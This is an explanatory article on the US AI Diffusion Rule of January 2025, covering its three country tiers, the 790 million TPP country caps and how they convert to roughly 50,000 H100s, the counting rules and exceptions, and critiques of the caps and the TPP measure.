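# The AI Diffusion Rule's country caps on AI chips, counted in Total Processing Performance

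## What did the AI Diffusion Rule limit, and in what unit?

The AI Diffusion Rule was a January 2025 US export regulation that limited how much computing power, in the form of advanced AI chips, sellers could ship to most countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, gave it the full title "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". Its best-known provision set a ceiling for each country for 2025 to 2027. People usually quote this ceiling as 50,000 chips, but the regulation defines it as 790 million units of Total Processing Performance (TPP), a score for how fast a chip can do arithmetic.

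### From a licence for China to a licence for everywhere

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most American goods don't need one. BIS lists the items that may need one in the Commerce Control List, where the fastest AI chips fall under category 3A090. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination, buyer and intended use. The regulations also set out how BIS will treat an application. Under a "presumption of approval", BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to, and under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant shows a reason to approve. For exports it considers low-risk, BIS may create a licence exception, which lets exporters ship without applying if they meet its conditions.

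BIS also claims authority outside the United States, over chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software and over resale from one foreign country to another. The rules cover the H100, the Nvidia chip that became the yardstick for the caps, even though the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put AI chips under this system in October 2022, when it required a licence for sending advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China. It had concluded that military and intelligence services there would use AI to plan operations faster, run autonomous military systems and track citizens. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites open-source reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres outside China. BIS calls this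 kind of leakage diversion, meaning that chips end up with someone other than the buyer on record. A year after the first rule, it therefore extended the licence requirement to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operated, and to more countries, though it would normally approve applications for those countries.

Both rounds rested on the view that even a few advanced chips do harm in the wrong hands. The AI Diffusion Rule added a concern about large numbers of chips almost anywhere. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that the most advanced AI models, if trained on chemical or biological data, may soon give people without expertise the protocols and troubleshooting help to make a weapon. Other models could support cyberattacks or mass surveillance. Training such a model requires a large cluster, meaning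 thousands of advanced chips working together for months, so a government that licenses large shipments of chips can influence where the models are made. BIS reasoned that every export carries some risk of theft or diversion, even one to a well-run company in an allied country, but that the risk varies a great deal and the largest clusters should be located where it is low.

The case for the cap depends on dangerous models requiring large clusters. If a small cluster could produce one, a limit on large purchases would not prevent it.

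BIS also saw drawbacks to holding chips back. Foreign companies might find good uses for AI that American ones would not, and American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead. So the agency wanted to permit sales as well as limit them. When it announced the rule, the White House said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model remotely, through an app or a programming interface.

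From January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send a 3A090.a chip (the upper band of the category) to any destination, though BIS made exceptions. The rule also required a licence for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

### Three groups of countries, and the dates

The worldwide requirement affected buyers to different degrees depending on their country. The rule divided countries into three groups, which commentators soon called Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3.

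Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, and the EU members Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. BIS gave two criteria for the list: the government had to have measures against diversion, and the country had to have a business environment in which firms would use advanced AI to further interests they shared with the United States. Companies there could keep buying chips without a licence once they certified, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to buyers outside the group.

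Tier 3 was Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and Russia. BIS kept its existing policy on chip exports to them, a presumption of denial under which it had been refusing nearly all applications.

All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), were in Tier 2. The tiers separated some close allies. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1, while the rest, including Poland and Portugal, were in Tier 2, along with Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. The Tier 2 countries were the ones with a cap, which the rule calls a country allocation. BIS would presume in favour of an application until the country had reached 790 million TPP, and after that its policy was to refuse. Small purchases and purchases by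 data centre companies with advance approval did not count towards the cap.

The restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were going. An Indian company's data centre in France could not use the exemption for France, and a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia faced the same presumption of denial as one in Shanghai. BIS had seen companies use subsidiaries to get around the earlier controls, and a rule based only on the delivery address would still have allowed this.

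The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and appeared in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, two days later. It was an "interim final rule", which is binding while the agency still collects comments. BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply, so that they could study the rule and respond to it, and delayed a few security requirements until 15 January 2026. BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025 it told its officials not to do so and said that it would formalise the rescission in a later notice, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

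### Total Processing Performance

A limit on a country's total needs a unit in which different chips add up. BIS already had one, in the technical notes to category 3A090, and the AI Diffusion Rule referred licence applicants to those notes for the calculation. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

with the result added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third: D = A × B + C. Most of a neural network's computation consists of this step, since each layer multiplies its inputs by the model's weights and sums the products. The 2 is there because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the chip's datasheet, in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) or TFLOPS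 (the same for numbers with a fractional part).

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. If the two inputs differ in length, the longer one counts. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second, and much AI work tolerates the loss of precision.

The notes also define the speed as the theoretical peak, at the highest figure the manufacturer claims, so nobody has to run a test. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP. The speed must be the one for dense matrices. Some chips can run faster by skipping part of the work when enough of the numbers in a matrix are zero, a technique known as sparsity. Manufacturers often advertise this faster rate, but it doesn't count toward TPP.

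The US measured computer performance for export controls long before the AI Diffusion Rule. Until 2006 it used composite theoretical performance (CTP), counted in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the agencies dropped CTP because it did not adequately separate systems built from cheap, widely available microprocessors from the specialised vector supercomputers that mattered more to national security. As BIS defines it, CTP's replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, covers only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. Scientific simulation often needs numbers that long, but AI chips get most of their speed from much shorter ones. An H100 can perform 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and nearly fifteen times as many at 16 bits.

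BIS introduced a measure that did count calculations on short numbers, called "bits × TOPS", in the chip controls of October 2022, and set the licence threshold at 4,800. Exporters complained that they could not calculate it. The rule did not define "operations" and the industry had no consistent definition, so two engineers could score the same chip differently. BIS agreed and considered writing a practitioner's guide, but decided with its technical advisory committee to rewrite the measure instead. The new measure, TPP, was part of the October 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November. The threshold was still 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

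BIS added a second test at the same time. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is 5.92 or more. Without that test, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips.

These rules classified each chip individually as above or below the threshold. In response to comments in 2023, BIS pointed out that 3A090 measures the performance of a single chip, whereas Adjusted Peak Performance measures that of many chips together. The AI Diffusion Rule also used TPP to measure total quantities of chips. Applicants had to add up the TPP of all the chips in an order that were above the 3A090.a threshold, and BIS would add up the totals for the orders it had licensed for each country.

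### What 790 million TPP comes to in chips

NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the SXM version, the faster of its two models, and marks the figure with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of the university's computing cluster, explains that the figure assumes sparsity and that the speed is half as high without it. The chip's Total Processing Performance can be calculated from this in two steps.

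- 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion dense operations per second
- 989.5 × 16 bits = 15,832 TPP

(In the formula's own terms MacTOPS is 494.75, and 2 × 494.75 × 16 gives the same result.)

At 8 bits the H100 runs twice as fast as at 16 bits, at 1,979 trillion dense operations per second, but the numbers are half as long, so the score is again 15,832 (1,979 × 8). At 64 bits the score would be only 4,288 (67 × 64), but the exporter has to use the highest score. An H100 therefore scores more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

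The country cap divides out as 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 49,900 chips.

The commonly used figure of 50,000 is this result, rounded. The regulation sets the cap in TPP, and the number of H100s is a conversion from it. The White House referred to "50,000 advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip the H100 is) without naming a model, but officials almost certainly meant the H100. The same announcement gave limits of about 1,700 GPUs for small orders and 320,000 for approved national companies. Dividing the TPP limits behind those two figures by 15,832, the H100's TPP, gives 1,699 and 319,858.

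That count assumes the SXM version of the H100. The H100 also comes as a slower PCIe card, whose datasheet lists 1,513 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity. This equals 12,104 TPP per card, so a country could have received about 65,300 of them under the same cap.

Because the cap was counted in TPP rather than chips, analysts often speak of H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 15,832 TPP, whatever hardware supplies it. The cap of 790 million TPP was about 50,000 H100-equivalents, so a country buying only chips with twice the H100's score would have reached its limit at about 25,000 chips. The H200, which the computing specialist Glenn Lockwood describes as the same processor with more and faster memory, counts as one H100-equivalent because TPP does not measure memory. The TPP cap would have allowed fewer chips as they improved, whereas a cap of 50,000 chips would have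 allowed more total computing speed with each new generation of hardware.

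## How was a country's total counted, and who was outside it?

Whenever BIS approved a licence for an order to a Tier 2 country, it was to add the order's TPP to that country's total. BIS never enforced the rule, so the evidence for how the count would have worked comes from the regulation, the explanation BIS published with it, and a web page where BIS planned to post the totals.

### From a purchase order to a country's total

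The count toward a country's cap began with a sale. Exporters applying for a licence had to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, according to the instructions reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The sale could depend on BIS granting the licence, but BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. Exporters therefore couldn't reserve part of a country's cap for customers they hoped to find later.

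The exporter entered the order's total TPP on the application form. A server's TPP was the sum of its chips' TPP, so a server with eight H100s counted as 126,656 TPP. Exporters selling to several capped countries had to file a separate application for each.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in § 742.6(b)(10)(iii) of its regulations that it would add up the TPP "licensed to each destination cumulatively beginning in 2025". An order therefore counted against the cap when BIS licensed it, whether or not the chips ever arrived. Licences normally lasted a year, and that paragraph has no provision for restoring the unused part of an expired licence to the cap.

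Once a country had reached its cap, BIS had a "policy of denial" for further applications, harsher wording than the "presumption of denial" for Tier 3. The paragraph setting this policy doesn't cover an order that would take a country past its cap. If a country had room for 5,000 more chips and an exporter applied to send 8,000, BIS might have licensed 5,000 or refused the whole order.

Exporters could not see their competitors' applications, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promised a public running total. Its web page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published with the rule, had a "Country Allocation Dashboard" for each country's allocation and the TPP licensed to date. On 15 January 2025 the page gave 1 January as the start of the count, but by 10 February BIS had changed this to 13 January, the day the rule took effect.

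Those twelve days probably mattered less than the four months that followed. Until the compliance date of 15 May, exporters could send chips without a licence to any country that the 2023 controls did not cover. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it would count exports from the effective date. But it planned to count them using the purchase orders in licence applications, and exporters who needed no licence would not have applied for one.

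Every country had the same cap, whatever its size. *The Parting Blow*, a commentary on the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, predicted that a single allocation for all, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", would be "a compliance nightmare for everyone, including BIS". The cap was easy to look up, but it was harder to tell which orders it restricted, because BIS sorted applications by the buyer's headquarters as well as by destination.

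If a French company without any special approval wanted chips for a data centre in India, its Tier 1 headquarters gave it a presumption of approval with no limit, but buyers in India had that presumption only up to India's cap. BIS totalled licences by destination, so the order would have counted toward India's total, but the regulation does not make clear whether BIS would have refused it once India had reached the cap. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a brief from an Indian defence think tank, warned that ambiguities in the method for country allocations could make the rule hard to implement.

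A government could obtain a larger cap by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS could then up to double the country's allocation, to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 99,800 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described these as agreements to align a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. An exporter who wanted to sell beyond a cap could prompt talks by saying so in the application and naming the foreign officials BIS should contact. BIS was to list the successful countries in a supplement to the regulations, but the list was still empty on 28 July 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

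### What "cumulative installed base" meant

BIS described the 790 million TPP as a "permitted cumulative installed base". An installed base is the equipment in place at a given moment, as opposed to the amount delivered in a year. The phrase told exporters that the cap covered all three years together. A country with licences for 500 million TPP in 2025 had 290 million left until the end of 2027, and did not get a fresh 790 million each January. (In one passage of its explanation, the Bureau of Industry and Security instead wrote of totalling the licences "in a given calendar year". That doesn't fit a three-year cap, and the regulation is the binding text.)

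A country's total left out everything that exporters had shipped before 2025 and did not fall when equipment broke, so it did not measure the installed base. A country with 30,000 H100s already running at the end of 2024 could still receive about 49,900 more, the same number as a country that had none. At the cap, the first country would have had 60% more computing power than the second, but the dashboard would have shown the same figure for both.

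It is less certain whether broken chips still counted toward a country's total. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that chips would stop counting toward a country's allocation after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". It put the same provision into the regulation for NVEUs, the companies with national approval, but not into the paragraph on countries. Under that paragraph, BIS only adds up licences, and a chip's failure does not change the amount licensed.

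BIS may well have intended the same treatment for both. Still, an exporter who wanted to replace 1,000 failed chips in a country at its cap could have relied only on the explanation. BIS would also have had trouble checking the number, since the rule required twice-yearly chip inventories from approved data centre companies but not from ordinary licence holders.

### Small buyers and factories

BIS counted only the chips it licensed, so chips that exporters could ship without an individual licence did not count toward a country's total. The comparison below shows the main allowances alongside the country cap, with H100-equivalents rounded to the nearest hundred.

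| Allowance | Who shared it | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country allocation | All buyers under ordinary licences in one Tier 2 country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country allocation with government assurances | The same buyers | Up to 1.58 billion | Up to 99,800 |
| LPP | One ultimate parent company, each calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| NVEU, first quarter of 2025 | One company in one country | 633 million | 40,000 |
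| NVEU, 2027 | One company in one country | 5.064 billion | 319,900 |
| UVEU | One Tier 1 company, worldwide | 25% of the company's TPP outside Tier 1, and 7% in any one country there; for US companies, also 50% outside the US | Depends on the company's size |

The Low Processing Performance exception (LPP) was for purchases too small to train a leading model. The White House expected universities, medical institutions and research organisations to be typical users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) defines the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group couldn't get extra allowances by ordering through subsidiaries. If a Tier 1 company owned chips that another organisation would operate, it could count them against the operator's limit instead of its own.

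Before shipping, the exporter had to get a certificate from the buyer stating that the order would not take the buyer over the yearly limit, and had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, also required advance notice to BIS. A buyer that reached 26.9 million TPP had to report this itself. Sales through distributors did not qualify. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), a US government bulletin for exporters, introduced a separate code for LPP shipments in electronic export filings, which let officials distinguish them from other trade.

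BIS set no limit on the number of LPP buyers in a country. One parent company could receive 80.7 million TPP under the LPP exception over the three years. Ten companies using the exception in full would have received 807 million TPP, more than the country's whole cap, and none of it would have counted toward the country's official total.

To limit the damage to supply chains, BIS created a separate exception for private companies that developed, manufactured or stored chips and the computers containing them. Chips sent to a Malaysian factory that assembled H100 servers for American customers would not have counted against Malaysia's allocation, although exporters had to keep a record of the chips entering and leaving each site. The factory would not have been allowed to train AI models on the chips. An older exception covered chips that manufacturers do not design or market for data centres,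 such as fast gaming cards, and BIS widened it to every country outside Tier 3.

### Approved data centre companies

Companies that wanted far more chips could apply to become validated end users (VEUs). Those approved had to meet security requirements and open their records to BIS, but did not need a separate licence for each shipment. Purchases by national VEUs (NVEUs) and universal VEUs (UVEUs) did not count toward a country's cap.

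An NVEU's approval covered one country, and a company that wanted to build in another had to apply again. An NVEU's allocation started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 and rose by 316.5 million a quarter until early 2026, then by 791.25 million a quarter to reach 5.064 billion at the start of 2027. From the second quarter of 2026, a single approved company could add slightly more computing power each quarter than all the ordinary buyers in its host country could license in three years.

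BIS based the schedule on its estimate of the clusters that developers would need to train the largest models, and set the allocations about a year behind that estimate. It seems to have planned in round numbers of H100s, because every figure in the schedule is a multiple of 158.25 million TPP. That equals 10,000 chips at 15,825 TPP each, and the H100's TPP is within 0.05% of that, at 15,832.

By 2027 one NVEU could hold 6.4 times its host country's cap (5,064 ÷ 790). BIS allowed several NVEUs in the same country, each with its own allocation, so the rule set no fixed ceiling on a Tier 2 country's total computing power. The cap limited only what buyers could obtain under ordinary licences.

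BIS still decided whom to approve. Under one of its guidelines, Tier 2 companies could get NVEU status only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, although elsewhere in the rule BIS treated seeking such assurances as optional. NVEU applicants also had to describe how they could verify that the chips had stayed in the authorised country. BIS gave the example of measuring "ping times" between the chips and nearby secure servers, because a signal takes longer to travel to a distant chip and back.

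A UVEU's limits were shares of all the advanced AI chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. A UVEU was a Tier 1 company with approval to build in many countries. An American UVEU with 500,000 H100s could place up to 250,000 of them (50%) outside the United States. Up to 125,000 of the 500,000 (25%) could be outside Tier 1, with no more than 35,000 (7%) in any one Tier 2 country. The company would have needed sites in at least four Tier 2 countries to use the full 25%.

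The UVEU limits were shares of a company's worldwide holdings, so a company could build more in Tier 2 if it also built more at home. Once those holdings passed about 713,000 H100s, the 7% limit allowed it more than the 49,900 H100s a whole country could obtain under ordinary licences.

BIS planned to check these limits with inventories. Every 1 February and 1 August, a VEU had to account for its chips facility by facility, including those it had received but not yet installed and those it had lost, broken, moved or sold. Every 15 January and 15 July, it also had to report the chips it had received under its approval, and NVEUs had to add a list of their current customers. For these companies, BIS would have had a count of installed chips to compare with the limit and a record of broken chips to subtract.

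### An invented country

Suppose BIS has not yet licensed anything for Norland, an invented Tier 2 country. In early 2025, a Norland data centre company with no special approval obtains a licence for 30,000 H100s.

- 30,000 × 15,832 = 474,960,000 TPP used
- 790,000,000 − 474,960,000 = 315,040,000 TPP left
- 315,040,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 19,900 more H100s

A Norland university then buys 1,500 H100s under LPP. The chips total 23.7 million TPP, which is within the university's limit for the year. The purchase does not change Norland's total, but the exporter has to notify BIS beforehand if the chips travel in a single shipment.

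Next, an American cloud company with UVEU status installs 40,000 H100s in Norland. These don't count toward the total either. To stay within the 7% limit, the company must own at least 571,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Norland's buyers have now acquired 71,500 H100s, well above the country cap of 49,900, but the dashboard would show only 474.96 million TPP, or 60% of the allocation.

In the third quarter of 2025 the first buyer becomes an NVEU. BIS covered this case in its online FAQ with a hypothetical "company ABC". Everything ABC received under a licence before approval counted against the host country's cap. Its new purchases after approval did not, because ABC no longer needed licences and had its own allocation.

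BIS was less clear about the 30,000 chips it had already licensed. It wrote that ABC's own allocation "will no longer count against the country TPP allocation". "No longer" suggests that BIS would subtract the earlier chips from Norland's total, returning it to zero and leaving room for 49,900 H100s. But ABC's new allocation had never counted against the country, so BIS may have meant only that future purchases would not count. Norland would then have room for only 19,900. BIS listed events that remove a chip from the count, such as damage and resale, but did not include a change in the owner's status. BIS did not change the answer when it updated the page in February.

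An NVEU's allocation covered its installed base, so the company's 30,000 chips would presumably use 474.96 million of the 1.266 billion TPP it could hold that quarter. If BIS also kept them in Norland's total, it would count the same chips twice, and Norland's other buyers could buy 30,000 fewer H100s.

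## Did TPP measure the right thing, and were the caps justified?

TPP measures arithmetic speed, so a country cap limited only the total calculating speed of a country's licensed chips. Some critics faulted the unit, but many more objected to the caps. BIS never enforced the caps, so most of the arguments about them are forecasts from early 2025, though later figures are relevant to some of these.

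### Memory and networking

To run an AI model, a chip must do arithmetic, fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with other chips. TPP measures only the arithmetic, which often isn't what limits the chip's speed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each one. It can spend more time waiting for the weights than multiplying them.

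The H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory, and the two chips counted the same toward a cap. Yet the H200 produces text up to 1.9 times as fast when running Llama 70B, a mid-sized open model, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an essay by the investment firm Wing VC. A server with eight H200s can also hold the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which needs about 1,053 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits. A server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes, so its operator has to compress the model or split it between servers.

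Arithmetic has also become a worse guide to how much AI work chips can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, proposed an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, used the index and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. On average, each unit of arithmetic could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6). A country with a fixed TPP cap could have served more users by buying its chips later.

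Training, BIS's main worry in the AI Diffusion Rule, depends less on memory speed than inference does. The chip processes many examples at once, so it uses each weight many times after fetching it. But training depends heavily on networking, because thousands of chips have to share their results. A country's TPP total would have been the same whether its 50,000 chips were in one cluster or spread across 500 unconnected buildings, although only the cluster could train a leading model.

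BIS has since added memory to one of its controls. In January 2026, it began reviewing some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) allows this review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies. With only the TPP limit, a manufacturer could have paired a modest processor with the fastest memory available and sold China a chip well suited to running models.

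### Would the caps have shrunk?

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the caps would become more restrictive as chips improved. It calculated that a cap equivalent to 50,000 H100s would allow 21,987 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,192 GB300s, and projected that that number would halve by 2027.

The conversions are about right. Nvidia's specifications for dense arithmetic give these scores:

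| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | Chips within 790 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 15,832 | Not supported | 49,900 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 21,900 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 13,200 |

The B200's score is the same at all three bit lengths, but the GB300's is highest at 4 bits. The GB300 performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. Because that is three times as many operations at half the bit length, the score is half again as high at 4 bits, and exporters have to use the highest score as the chip's TPP.

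That would have hurt buyers who had no use for such short numbers. Epoch AI bases the estimates in *AI chip sales* on 8-bit arithmetic because it understands that major AI labs now widely train with it. A country that used its whole cap on GB300s and ran them at 8 bits would have had the computing power of about 33,300 H100s, a third less than the cap appears to allow. To that extent, CSIS was right that the caps would shrink.

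The number of chips falls from 50,000 to 13,192 mostly because each new chip does more, though, not because the country loses computing power. But the country's share of the world's supply would have shrunk. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, quarterly sales grow 16-fold in three years. An order that was 1% of a quarter's sales at the start of 2025 would be about 0.06% at the end of 2027.

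In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI chip sales to date at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A country's cap was at most a third of one per cent of that. Later in 2026, Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter. At that rate, it would have shipped a country's three-year allowance in just over two days.

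The needs of the largest developers were growing faster still. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. BIS raised the limits for NVEUs every quarter to allow for such growth, but it left the country cap fixed. A fixed cap would have become stricter every year if the aim was to keep Tier 2 countries well behind the leading developers, but weaker if the aim was to prevent anyone from training a model above some fixed level of danger, since better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power.

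CSIS suggested revising the thresholds annually. BIS's January 2026 rule on China instead caps the TPP an exporter may ship to China and Macau, for each chip, at 50% of the TPP it has shipped to American customers, so the limit rises with American purchases.

### Who uses the chips

BIS would have counted chips by location, but customers can rent them from anywhere. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. A Polish company could have rented H100s in Germany without adding anything to Poland's total.

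For BIS, the more serious gap was that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. CSIS expected ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity by 2027, much of it in Malaysia. BIS would have presumptively denied ByteDance a licence to buy the chips itself, but chips that a Malaysian company bought and rented to ByteDance would have counted toward Malaysia's total like any others.

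*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI notes that US controls generally permitted such renting, subject to checks on the customer and the use. However, BIS issued a rule on remote access in November 2026.

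Licence applications would at least have given BIS a buyer's name for every counted chip. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Malaysia had to ask the United States which companies were importing advanced Nvidia chips, and that its minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the authorities lacked proper records.

### The case for counting TPP

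An exporter can calculate a chip's TPP from its datasheet before shipping it, and TPP can be used to compare chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google. Epoch AI uses a similar measure to estimate world chip supply. It divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Officials can also check a chip's TPP. The January 2026 rule requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment to China before export. But the laboratory must also confirm the chip's memory size, memory bandwidth and connection speed, so these are no harder to verify than TPP.

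The better argument for TPP is that a cap requires a single number that can be summed across chips. A score that combined arithmetic, memory and networking would have to weight each, and the right weights depend on the model and on whether the customer is training or running it. BIS can't know these things when it licenses a sale. Arithmetic was a reasonable choice for a rule about training large models, but it would be a poor one for limiting how many AI agents a country could run.

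### Did the caps address a real problem?

Supporters hoped the caps would do more than limit smuggling. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Heim (2025) asked whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, companies that wanted more chips than the cap allowed had to accept American security terms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in a public submission that the rule would keep powerful AI infrastructure from China and let the United States set standards for the technology. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, so it stood to lose less from the caps than the chipmaker Nvidia did.

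Better evidence has since appeared that chips leak to China through Tier 2 countries. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap can have other causes, but Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, also identified Southeast Asia as a likely route after studying trade data, company records and Chinese government documents.

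These findings show that BIS had a real problem to solve, but it is less clear whether the caps would have solved it. CSIS put the price of 50,000 H100s at about $1.25 billion, and Megaspeed spent at least 3.7 times that. A company buying on this scale in one country would have reached the cap and needed approval as an NVEU, which required giving BIS a list of its customers. A smuggler could instead have split the orders among shell companies with no common parent, each using the LPP exception for small purchases.

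In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the think tank IAPS blamed weak enforcement for chip smuggling. IAPS, which favours using export controls to steer computing power, recommended technology that verifies a chip's location and warned that overly broad or complex rules could strain cooperation with allies.

### Lost sales

Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hardest against the rule. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). Oracle had a particular reason to object, because CSIS thought its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably take it over the 7% limit for a UVEU in one Tier 2 country.

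Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) makes a wider economic argument that restricting foreign sales could erode the lead BIS wanted to protect, because those sales help pay for the next generation of American chips. It also argues that scarcity would raise prices and that the few approved companies would lobby to keep their privileges. But the commentary leaves out the country allocation. It predicts that most Tier 2 countries might be "largely unable to obtain significant quantities" of chips if only a handful of American companies became UVEUs, although buyers in each country could together have licensed 49,900 H100s without going through a UVEU.

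Defenders replied that few of the chips were going to Tier 2 countries anyway. The Carnegie Endowment noted that most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States, and expected the rule to affect mainly the few countries able to build major AI data centres. Later figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips* support this: 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18% or so went to all other countries, including Tier 1 partners, even though no caps were in force. Demand has also continued to exceed supply, so Nvidia could probably have found other buyers for most of the chips the caps would have blocked.

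The companies building data centres in Tier 2 countries had more to lose. CSIS expected Malaysia's data centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of it suited to the latest AI chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a country that used its whole cap on H100s would need up to 35 megawatts to run them. Even if servers and cooling doubled that, the chips would have used only about 4% of the capacity Malaysia was preparing for AI. To fill the rest, the owners would have needed NVEU approval or a UVEU as a tenant, and CSIS warned that those with large loans might not survive the wait. Big plans in India, Indonesia and Brazil were also at risk.

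Some Tier 2 countries would have gained from the rule. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates and parts of Central Asia already needed a licence for every advanced chip, and it would have let them make small purchases without one.

### Would buyers have turned to China?

Nvidia, Oracle and other opponents also argued that the caps would hand foreign markets to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. US officials answered that China had no chips to spare. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and China was still stockpiling and smuggling Western ones. CSIS criticised the rule but agreed with the officials about the near term. It cited a projection that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's leading chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States,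 most of them faster than Huawei's.

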